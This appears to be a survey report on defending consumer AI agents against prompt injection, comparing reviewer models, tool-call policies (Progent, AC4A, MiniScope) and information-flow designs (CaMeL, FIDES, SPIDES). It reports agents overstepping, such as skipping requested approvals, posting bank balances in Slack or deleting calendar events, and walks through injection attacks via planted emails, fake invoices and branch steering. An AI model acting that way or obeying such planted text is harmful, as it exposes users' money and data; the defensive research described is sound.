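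A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose the mode themselves, and people who approve actions manually may do different kinds of work.

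Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when asked about the whole task. A product could therefore show the user the plan and have a second model check the individual steps.

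Auto mode began as a research preview that was off by default in the Claude desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The data Anthropic published with the August change covers only Claude Code, where programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file and a reviewer can check whether a code repository is public. The data may not apply to email, because a sent message can't be taken back and whether to send it may depend on personal matters, such as a family quarrel, that the reviewer has no information about.

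### Shared mistakes and limited visibility

A second model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The reviewer in Codex is a Codex agent, and Anthropic uses one of its own Claude models. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that Anthropic's reviewer at launch was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, even if the agent ran on a different model. Models with similar training may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Synthetic tests can miss these shared mistakes because someone other than the agent wrote the harmful actions, whereas real overreach often starts with the agent misreading a request. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but the user's data would go to that company too.

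Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI nevertheless used GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting for auto-review in April 2026. Every review delays the agent, so a vendor has a reason to choose a fast reviewer over the best one.

Determined attackers can defeat such reviewers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its own guarantees safety. Anthropic recommends that people still check high-stakes changes themselves. It describes auto mode as an improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each one carefully.

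Users also see less of what the agent does. A prompt at least shows them what it is about to do, even if they approve it too quickly. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but an action the reviewer wrongly allows runs without any special notice. Users may not even know that the reviewer made a decision, as when the Claude chatbot skipped an approval that Michael and Roesner had asked for. A daily list of the messages, payments and deletions the reviewer had approved would help users notice mistakes, but often too late to undo them.

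## Rules on tool calls enforced by ordinary code

A reviewer model can misread a request or be misled by cleverly worded text. Deterministic enforcement instead relies on ordinary code, which persuasive wording cannot sway. A program outside the model compares each tool call and its arguments with a written policy and refuses any call the policy does not allow. The same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

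Services like Gmail already check OAuth scopes in ordinary code, but a single scope can cover a whole mailbox. A check between the agent and the service can also depend on the recipient of a message, or the amount and destination of a payment. Developers usually have to add this check themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but do not authorise individual calls by default.

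### A policy for the plumber's invoice

A short policy for the invoice task could look like this:

```
allow search_mail  when sender = the plumber's address
allow read_mail    when sender = the plumber's address
allow pay          when account = the plumber's account
                   and amount <= $250
refuse everything else
```

Suppose the stranger's instruction reaches the model anyway, perhaps because the plumber's email quotes it, and the model obeys. It then writes three calls:

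1. A mail search with the bank as the sender. The policy has a rule for searches, but the address doesn't match, so the program refuses.
2. A message to the stranger with the statements attached. No rule allows sending mail, so the program refuses again.
3. A payment of $240 to the plumber. This matches the third rule and goes through.

The attack fails and the plumber gets paid, although the attacker controlled the model for two of the three calls. The fake invoice also fails, because the agent cannot open it if it comes from a different address. If the attacker has forged the plumber's address, the agent can read the invoice, but the account number does not match.

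The policy works this well because it contains details the user never gave. "Pay the plumber's invoice" doesn't include an account number or a limit, so somebody has to supply them. The policy also checks each call separately, so it would let the agent pay the same $240 twice.

### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces policies of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a text pattern. The program checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, by default it sends the agent an error message that gives the reason and tells it to continue the task.

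A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. Many tasks turn out to need tool calls that this policy doesn't allow. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. The agent then reads a recent email that tells it to forward the inbox to a stranger called Eve.

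Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical statement can be true, to distinguish these changes. A proposed policy is a narrowing if the current policy already allows every call it would allow. Narrowings take effect immediately, and any other change is an expansion that needs approval. Limiting posts to one Slack name is a narrowing, while adding the Slack tool or allowing emails to Eve is an expansion. Eve's message may persuade the model to propose allowing those emails, but the change cannot take effect without approval.

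Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The share of attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. They report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

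In these runs the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates are impressive given that, but they don't demonstrate the solver's guarantee, which matters only if someone can reject an expansion. The protection came from the policy-writing model, which mostly did not propose what the attackers wanted. A policy written once from the request and never updated lowered the rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer, and the people in Yan's experiment were much less strict. Such reviewers would at least see few prompts, since only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions.

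Other researchers have since tested Progent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker that rewrites its text after learning which attempts worked. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared Progent with their own defences. Utility in the table is roughly the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Test of Progent | Attacks that got through | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 1.0% | About the same as without Progent |
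| Ma and colleagues, adapting attacker | 7.7%, against 52.4% with no defence | Up to 7 points lower |
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | 3.8% (24 of 629) | 60.8% (59 of 97 tasks) |
| *Agent-Sentry*, existing benchmarks | 11.6% | 93.7% |
| *Agent-Sentry*, its own benchmark | 2.3% | 69.2% |

The results are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ, and some of the 38 tasks that failed in *SecureClaw* would probably have failed even without Progent. Researchers with a rival system also have little reason to tune Progent carefully. Still, Progent let more attacks through in every outside test than in the original one. *Agent-Sentry* attributes the drop to 69.2 percent to a general weakness of allowlists, which block legitimate actions that nobody listed in advance.

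Some attacks work without a forbidden tool call. A dishonest hotel listing can persuade an agent to book that hotel instead of a better one, and the booking looks like any other. Shi and colleagues treat such attacks as out of scope and removed two of them from the benchmark. Progent also can't yet handle agents that work by clicking on a screen.

### AC4A: permissions on resources

A rule about a calendar tool might not control which part of the calendar the agent can see. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) sets permissions on the data, and each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)`. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means every January. A permission for a month covers its days, but permission to read never covers writing. Each app defines its own resources and actions.

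When the agent makes a call, the app's code works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing is left. Say the agent wants to read the entries for 14 to 16 October to suggest times to the plumber, and the user has granted reading for the 14th and 15th:

- at the start, the agent needs the 14th, 15th and 16th;
- after the first grant, it still needs the 15th and 16th;
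- after the second, it still needs the 16th, so AC4A refuses the call.

If the call needs several actions, AC4A repeats the subtraction for each one. In Sharma and Grossman's example, an agent asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting makes room by deleting other events. An agent allowed to read and create events, but not to write to existing ones, could not delete them.

The same permissions work for web pages if the app also identifies which parts of a page show which resource. A browser agent could then see Thursday's appointments without the rest of the month. This is finer control than a list of allowed websites, but the developers of every app or site must map their functions and pages correctly and write the subtraction code, and AC4A relies on the result. Even a correct map can leak a little information, because an agent that sees an entry for this week marked "weekly" also learns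 about next week.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for measured results. It tests AC4A, Progent and three other defences on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. Most security tests record only what the agent tried to do, but *Ajar* gives each defence thousands of calls that the task doesn't need and counts how many it would allow.

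In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The rent rises by 100, so the agent should change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct amount, but it also allowed 0, 0.01 and "12000.0". AC4A allowed all four amounts when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its permissions, and refused all four when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them. Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer model from the previous section, allowed 1,200 and refused 0 and 0.01. It did not review "12000.0". The reviewer did better on this task than either set of rules, probably because it could recognize that 0.01 was an implausible rent, whereas a rule that leaves the amount open accepts any number.

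Sharma and colleagues weight each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or another person. A defence's leakage is the total weight of the unneeded calls it allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls. If it blocks ten unneeded reads but allows one money transfer to a stranger, its leakage is 27/37, or 73 percent.

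Tight rules don't have to greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Two of the defences had nearly the same leakage, but with the one that leaked slightly less, the agent completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

Progent and AC4A both need somebody to decide what a task requires. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates this from the services' own lists of OAuth scopes. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that covers those calls and asks the user for any that are missing. The user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or always. MiniScope then checks each call and adds the user's real credentials only if the call is within the granted scopes.

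The difficulty is that scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions that an app can call are available through more than one chain of scopes. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore grant more than necessary. Zhu and colleagues state the task as an integer linear program:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, summed over all scopes v

subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 for every call i, summed over the scopes v for which subtree(v) ∩ S_i ≠ ∅

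with each x_v equal to 0 or 1

Here x_v is 1 if the user grants scope v. S_i is the set of scopes that permit call i, and subtree(v) is v and all the narrower scopes below it. The constraint means that each call needs at least one granted scope that permits it. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it permits.

For a small invented example, suppose the agent has to look up the plumber's visit and read the calendar's time zone. The service offers four scopes:

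| Scope | Functions it permits | Look up an event | Read the time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: events | 4 | Yes | No |
| B: calendar details | 3 | No | Yes |
| C: schedule | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| D: full access | 20 | Yes | Yes |

The problem is to minimise the number of functions granted, 4x_A + 3x_B + 5x_C + 20x_D, subject to x_A + x_C + x_D ≥ 1 for the event and x_B + x_C + x_D ≥ 1 for the time zone. A and B together grant seven functions, C alone grants five and D alone grants 20. Every other valid choice adds a scope to one of these and raises the total, so the answer is C. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would have led to A and B, which grant two more functions than C.

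Whether C is the safest choice depends on what the functions do. Counting them treats reading a time zone and sending mail as equally sensitive, so a scope that only sends mail gets a very low score. Zhu and colleagues let developers replace the count with other measures. If C permitted seven functions, it would tie with A and B together, and the user might well prefer one option to the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best set is unique.

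The solver adds 1 to 6 percent to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same task to language models, the commercial ones found the smallest set 70 to 83 percent of the time and the open ones 20 to 34 percent. They also applied the solver to real connectors and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permitted 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra functions included changing and deleting emails, although the connector was advertised only for reading them.

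Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and the number of prompts, but not completed tasks or successful attacks. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on their habits.

In the invoice task, MiniScope would probably catch the stranger's request. The agent has permission to read mail but would need permission to send it to forward the statements, so the user would see a prompt for a permission that paying a bill doesn't require. But if the user had also asked the agent to write back to the plumber, the agent would already have permission to send mail, and MiniScope doesn't check recipients. Zhu and colleagues say they do not protect against attacks within a granted scope. They could add checks on tool-call arguments, but they worry that the extra prompts would lead users to approve everything.

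### Showing the agent what its rights cost

MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes for the plan it receives, so a plan that uses more access than the task needs results in overly broad permissions. An agent that decides to search the whole mailbox for an invoice needs broader permissions than one that opens the latest email from the plumber. Zhou and Zhang stress in their survey that different routes to the same goal can require different rights, and that the agent picks the route.

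Elastic least privilege, the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues with a budget for extra rights, is meant to influence that choice. It shows the planner, the part of the agent that selects the next action, how much of the budget each new right would take up and how much its unused rights already take up. The planner can then give up the unused rights.

A coding assistant that needs to find out why a build fails could read the logs, or change some code and see what happens. If its session already has one of the three elements of the forbidden combination, the system counts 1.5 units for each minute the agent keeps the right to read, or 4.5 for each minute it keeps the right to write. Over ten minutes, the total is 15 units for reading or 45 for writing. If the agent often needs the same right, the system can suggest that the owner add it to the permanent set.

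Pricing access is an old idea. A 2004 report for the US intelligence community proposed risk tokens that employees would spend to see documents. Later designs relied on people saving their budget because running out might trigger an audit. Parkinson and colleagues note that the threat of an audit would not deter an agent. It may ignore the prices unless its developers give it a reason to keep its spending low, so the budget has to be a hard limit. A hijacked agent would presumably spend whatever it had left, so pricing seems better suited to limiting overreach, where the agent takes a powerful tool simply because it is available.

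### Who writes the policy

A deterministic check applies its policy the same way every time, but the policy itself can be wrong. In Progent, a model writes the policy, and a model also wrote AC4A's permissions for the Ajar tests. Sharma and colleagues found that leakage varied between models and between repeated runs of the same questions against the same defence.

The right policy is harder to guess when a request is vague. Ma and colleagues distinguish requests that specify everything from requests that leave out details, such as "pay the bill in this file", where the amount and payee are in the file, and requests that leave out even the actions, such as "do everything on my to-do list". Nobody can write a tight policy for the to-do list before reading it. On many such tasks, Progent allowed only tools that read data. This helped keep attack success at or below 11 percent for every kind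 of request, but an agent that can only read data can't complete most of the items on a to-do list.

Prompt injection can also target the policy itself. The first policy is fairly safe if the model that writes it sees only the user's own words, but people paste emails and web pages into their requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader rights than the user intended. Later updates have to take account of what the agent has read, so an attacker can target the model that writes the policy instead of the agent. When Shi and colleagues planted text telling the model to permit the attacker's tools, the attack success rate rose only slightly. One reason may be that Progent first asks the model whether an update is needed without showing it the new text.

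The fake invoice is a harder case. Suppose the first policy allows one payment to any account, because the user's request contains no account number. The agent reads the fake invoice, and the model proposes limiting the payment to the account shown there. This allows less than before, so the solver classifies it as a narrowing and applies it without asking the user. The policy now permits a payment only to the attacker. If the first policy had allowed no payments, the same proposal would have been an expansion and the user would have seen it, though few people would notice that the account number was wrong. A rule to catch this would have to check where the number came from.

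Handwritten rules work very well when people know exactly what to forbid. On ASB, they reduced attack success to zero. But the people who wrote those rules were security researchers who knew the tools, unlike the volunteers in Yan's experiment. The vendor or the user could sensibly set a few prohibitions in advance, such as never paying more than $500, and let a model write the narrower policy for each task. Progent supports this by checking the fixed rules first and not letting any task policy override their prohibitions.

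### What 21 research systems offer

Michael and Roesner, who tested the five commercial agents, also surveyed 21 research systems that let users set permissions. They checked whether each system required little effort from the user, specified its policy formally, and enforced that policy deterministically. Twelve systems met the first criterion, 11 the second and 12 the third. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three, but they list one system, FORGE, as meeting each criterion, so their conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "fully".

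Progent and MiniScope have formal specifications and deterministic enforcement, but Michael and Roesner don't count them among the low-effort systems. AC4A comes closer to being low-effort because users can describe permissions in plain language. However, it lacks a complete formal specification, and Michael and Roesner don't classify its enforcement as deterministic because it runs functions supplied by each app, and those functions could call a language model. None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. That code is usually a small part of the agent and would be a good place to start proving correctness.

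Only six of the systems, including Progent, AC4A and MiniScope, clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. In MiniScope and one other system, a change takes effect only between sessions, so a user who wanted to withdraw an agent's access to their mail halfway through a long task would have to end the session. Commercial agents are generally better at letting users change permissions, even though they rely on prompts and reviewer models to enforce them.

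## Keeping untrusted text away from private data and actions

A rule on tool calls can limit a payment to one account, but it usually can't check whether the account number came from the user or from a stranger's email. Information flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and blocks actions that would move the data somewhere its label doesn't allow. A cruder approach, which needs no labels, is to avoid giving an agent certain abilities at the same time.

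### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent connected to a mailbox easily meets all three, because anyone can send it text. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but outside communication is hard to block. An agent that can't send mail may still load a web page or image whose address contains the stolen text, or show the user a link that sends the text when clicked.

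Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties before its context is cleared:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers payments and deletions that leak nothing. An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own. Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or "another reliable means of validation".

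Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, but then it would never see an invoice from a new plumber. It could work without private data, but that makes little sense for a mailbox. The third option, and the realistic one for a general assistant, is to let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

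Muse reads strangers' messages, holds private data and acts on accounts, so under Meta's own rule it needs supervision. Approval prompts provide that supervision for purchases. Robb's Marketplace sale is harder to reconcile with the rule, because standing permission to answer buyers hardly counts as validating each answer.

An agent can also give up abilities as it works. It could compare insurance offers on the open web without any private data, then permanently disconnect from the outside before opening the user's current policy. This works for research, but not for a task that ends with a payment or a reply. Meta concedes that users may approve actions without checking them, and that asking for approval works badly when agents run in the background.

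### Labels for trust and secrecy

The Rule of Two applies to the agent as a whole. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each piece of data two labels. The trust label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on who could have written the data. The secrecy label lists who may read it. The user's request is trusted. The plumber's email is untrusted, and its secrecy label lists the plumber and the user.

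When an agent derives new data z from x and y, the labels combine as follows:

trust(z) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, because nobody can reliably work out which parts of the context influenced the output. Suppose the agent writes a summary from a bank statement that the user and their accountant may read, and a letter that the user and their partner may read. Only the user may read the summary, since nobody else may read both sources. If the context also included a stranger's email, the summary is untrusted as well.

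Before a tool call runs, ordinary code applies one or both of these tests:

- trusted action: nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make the call, or any argument that has to be trusted;
- permitted flow: everyone who would receive the data is on its list of readers.

A payment or password change must pass the trusted-action test, but a tool call that only sends data needs to pass just one of the two tests. If the user writes "send my March statement to my new accountant", the agent may send it even though the accountant isn't yet on the list, because only the user's words led to the call. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, it may send the statement only if the accountant is on the list.

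This exception lets the agent follow the user's wishes, but it also lets the model's own mistakes through. An agent posted Shane Mac's bank balances in Slack, and the trusted-action test would have allowed the post if nothing untrusted had entered the agent's context. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such checks can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not against a model that misreads its task.

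Labels also miss some indirect leaks. If an agent replies to a stranger only when the user's balance is above $1,000, the reply reveals something about the balance without containing it. Costa and colleagues don't try to stop these leaks because doing so would rule out too many ordinary actions.

The bigger practical problem is that one email makes the whole context untrusted, so the agent can't pay even a genuine invoice. When Costa and colleagues added these checks to an ordinary agent in the AgentDojo benchmark, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in banking and from 93.3 to 20 percent on Slack. To be more useful, an agent has to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that makes the decisions.

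### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading anything

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass along without access to their contents.

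CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds on this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains its design with a similar example to the plumber's invoice. For the invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request, "pay the plumber's invoice", but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

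```
email   = find_latest_invoice_email()
details = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account = details.account, amount = details.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the text came from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format.
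4. The interpreter records that both values came from the email, so both are untrusted.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy. Here the policy might allow payments to accounts the user has saved and require a question about any other.

If the email also contains the stranger's instruction to forward the bank statements, the quarantined model may be misled, but it can only fill in an amount and an account number. No line of the program sends mail, so the statements stay in the mailbox.

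The fake invoice doesn't change the program, but it supplies a false account number. The CaMeL paper pointed out that Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL catches the number at step 5 because it came from an email and doesn't match a saved account. Progent could treat the attacker's number as a harmless narrowing of its policy.

A genuine invoice from a new plumber would trigger the same prompt, since its account number also came from an email. The labels only record where a number came from, so the user still has to check that it is correct, perhaps by phoning the plumber. The prompt can at least show which email supplied the number.

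CaMeL could also limit what the vendor sees. The privileged model needs to be capable, but it receives only the user's request. The quarantined model, which reads the mail, does a simpler task, so a smaller model might do it on the user's own device. The privileged model's vendor would then never receive the mail.

Accounts of CaMeL's performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the CaMeL and FIDES papers, say that agents using such defences lose up to 30 percent of tasks. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that relies on ordinary users to do this.

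The program itself can also be hard to analyse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions that redirect a program, that make it hard to determine in advance where information will go. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

### FIDES and PRUDENTIA: deciding step by step

CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole program before any action is taken, while FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name and the rest of the result.

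The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the context untrusted, and later payments fail the check. To make this less limiting, the design lets the quarantined model give a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "does this email ask for a meeting?" A policy can allow actions based on that answer because one word can't contain a new instruction, although the sender could still cause the model to give the wrong answer.

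FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo test after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. With the policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. The perfect score also depended partly on the labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A vendor has no list of the fields that future attacks will use.

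Many of the tasks FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block. In a banking task, for example, the agent might have to read a bill in a file and pay it, but opening the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. In other cases the model mixed up variable names or read something it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better than GPT-4o.

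PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, asks the user for approval when a check fails, but is designed to avoid such requests where possible. It gives the model the data's labels and the tests each tool has to pass, so the model can look for a route that needs no approval. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and which calls it plans to make afterwards.

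It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes the label to trusted. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require a sensitive action, endorsing the email reduces the number of approval prompts from ten to one.

With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA asked about half as many questions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent, compared with 75.7 percent). With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of tasks without asking any questions, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

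Endorsement saves effort by letting one answer authorise more. A user who endorses the to-do list without noticing an eleventh item planted by an attacker has authorised that item too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people recognise attacks when asked, but participants in Yan's experiment often failed to recognise overreach.

### SPIDES: labels inside web pages

A program can work out some labels for an email from its sender and recipients. A web page is harder to label because a single page of an online shop may contain the shop's own buttons, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card. Clicks are also ambiguous, since a click can open a page or delete an account.

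In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask website operators to label each element in the page's code. The user keeps a list of websites whose operators they trust to do this, and SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. On the shop's page, it would replace both the review and the card number with variables.

SPIDES allows a click or form submission on a trusted site only if it passes the trusted-action test, because the user may have an account there. For clicks on other sites, and for typing without submitting, passing either test is enough. SPIDES asks the user about anything that fails, but it always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, because it can't determine their effects beforehand.

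Zverev and colleagues built a test called MicroNet with 28 linked websites, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed an unusually strong attacker. In most attacks, as soon as the main model read the planted instruction, the test replaced its next actions with the attacker's, so a good result can't come from a model that happens to resist the wording. SOPGuard, a rival defence that asks only when data moves from one website to another, let 53 to 73 percent of the attacks through.

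Bracketed figures in the table are for an agent with no defence unless otherwise noted. The FIDES completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Questions and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 0 (152) | 50% (84%) | Refuses instead of asking |
| PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo, with o4-mini | 0, if the user refuses every attack | 73.2% | 19.2 questions over all completed tasks (FIDES: 36.8) |
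| PRUDENTIA on WASP, four models | 0% (15–61%) | 50–85% (25–73%) | No questions |
| SPIDES on MicroNet, five models | 0% (57–96%) | 67–86% (58–91%) | 1.84 questions per completed task; $0.37–$1.42 per task ($0.17–$0.66) |

The designs were tested on different tasks and models, so the rows can't be used to rank them. WASP was particularly easy for PRUDENTIA because an agent can do the benchmark's user tasks, commenting on or upvoting posts on imitations of Reddit and GitLab, without reading what strangers wrote. The undefended agent completed fewer tasks because it sometimes followed strangers' instructions instead.

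SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of a task, largely because its models had to process more text. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than the undefended agent. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some responses when the model's input contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES kept some of that material out of the input.

Users can undo the protection by getting the list of trusted sites wrong. If someone forgets to add their bank, SPIDES treats their bank statements as public. The lists of readers also name websites rather than people, so SPIDES can't distinguish an accountant from a stranger if the agent emails both through the same site. The trusted-action test would still stop the agent from clicking "send" on its own after reading the stranger's instructions.

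### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

An agent can't fully plan a task like "do what the plumber asks in this email" without reading the email. CaMeL can't add steps that it finds there, FIDES can no longer take most sensitive actions once it reads the text, and PRUDENTIA has to ask the user. In AgentDojo, the right actions depended on what the agent read in 5 percent of office tasks, but in more than 40 percent of banking and Slack tasks.

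Agents that work through the screen have a related difficulty because they normally look at the screen after every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan in advance with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

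### False content in a fixed plan

A fixed plan keeps an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their agent's plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and ended up on the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking another model to confirm what is on the screen, makes the attack harder, but they devised attacks aimed at both checks.

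*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defence that fixes more of the plan in advance, including which destinations and tools each branch may use. If a security-critical value is missing and no authorised source can supply it, COBRA prompts the user for it before finalising the plan. For the plumber's invoice, the user would have to enter the account number at the start, which would defeat the fake invoice unless the user copied the number from it.

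Attackers can also target what the agent tells the user. Costa and colleagues describe an email that causes the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. If the agent shows this summary to the user, there is no forbidden tool call to block, and the user may miss a real bill. FIDES can require trusted arguments when an agent sends a summary to someone else, but the agent could then not send summaries of ordinary mail.

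### Who labels the data

A company's documents often have access lists that can supply secrecy labels. An agent in the home has less information for assigning such labels. The sender and recipients of an email suggest who may read it, and mail servers can often verify the sender's address. But a message from a verified address isn't safe if somebody has broken into the sender's account.

Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling web pages would be easy for most operators, much like the accessibility information websites already provide. That seems optimistic, because a website gains little from labels until popular agents use them. A site that mislabels a review as trusted can also let it steer the agent, and mislabelling a button as untrusted may cause the agent to ask needless questions.

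Labels also have to stay attached to data as it moves between agents and tools. Zhou and Zhang point out that a limit on who may receive data must still apply to any helper agents and tools the data passes through. If an agent sends a bank statement to an outside service to convert it into a spreadsheet, the service has already received the statement, and the spreadsheet may come back without the original label.

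### Use in products

No major consumer agent appears to use CaMeL, FIDES, PRUDENTIA or SPIDES. Microsoft has come closest, adding FIDES in May 2026 to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature that they have to turn on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that if a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats the tool's output as trusted and public. An unlabelled mailbox would therefore get no protection. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled data as untrusted instead.

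Muse's Sentinel also runs its check just before data leaves. SiliconANGLE describes the check as matching a transfer to a policy, which doesn't require knowing which texts influenced the message. Labels would add that information.

The restrictions fit awkwardly with the main attraction of a consumer agent, which is that people can ask it for almost anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

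A vendor could still adopt part of the approach without waiting for websites to label their pages. It could trust only the user's words, saved contacts and saved payees, and require every recipient and account number to come from one of them. The agent could read and draft as freely as before. It would have to ask the user before paying a new plumber, and the prompt could show which email the account number came from.

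## Limits on payments, messages and deletions

The controls described so far try to stop wrong actions before they happen, but each misses some. The resulting harm depends on the action. A user can restore a wrongly archived newsletter in a second, but nobody can get back bank statements that an agent has sent to a stranger. A vendor can limit the damage by letting the agent act freely where mistakes are easy to undo and restricting it elsewhere.

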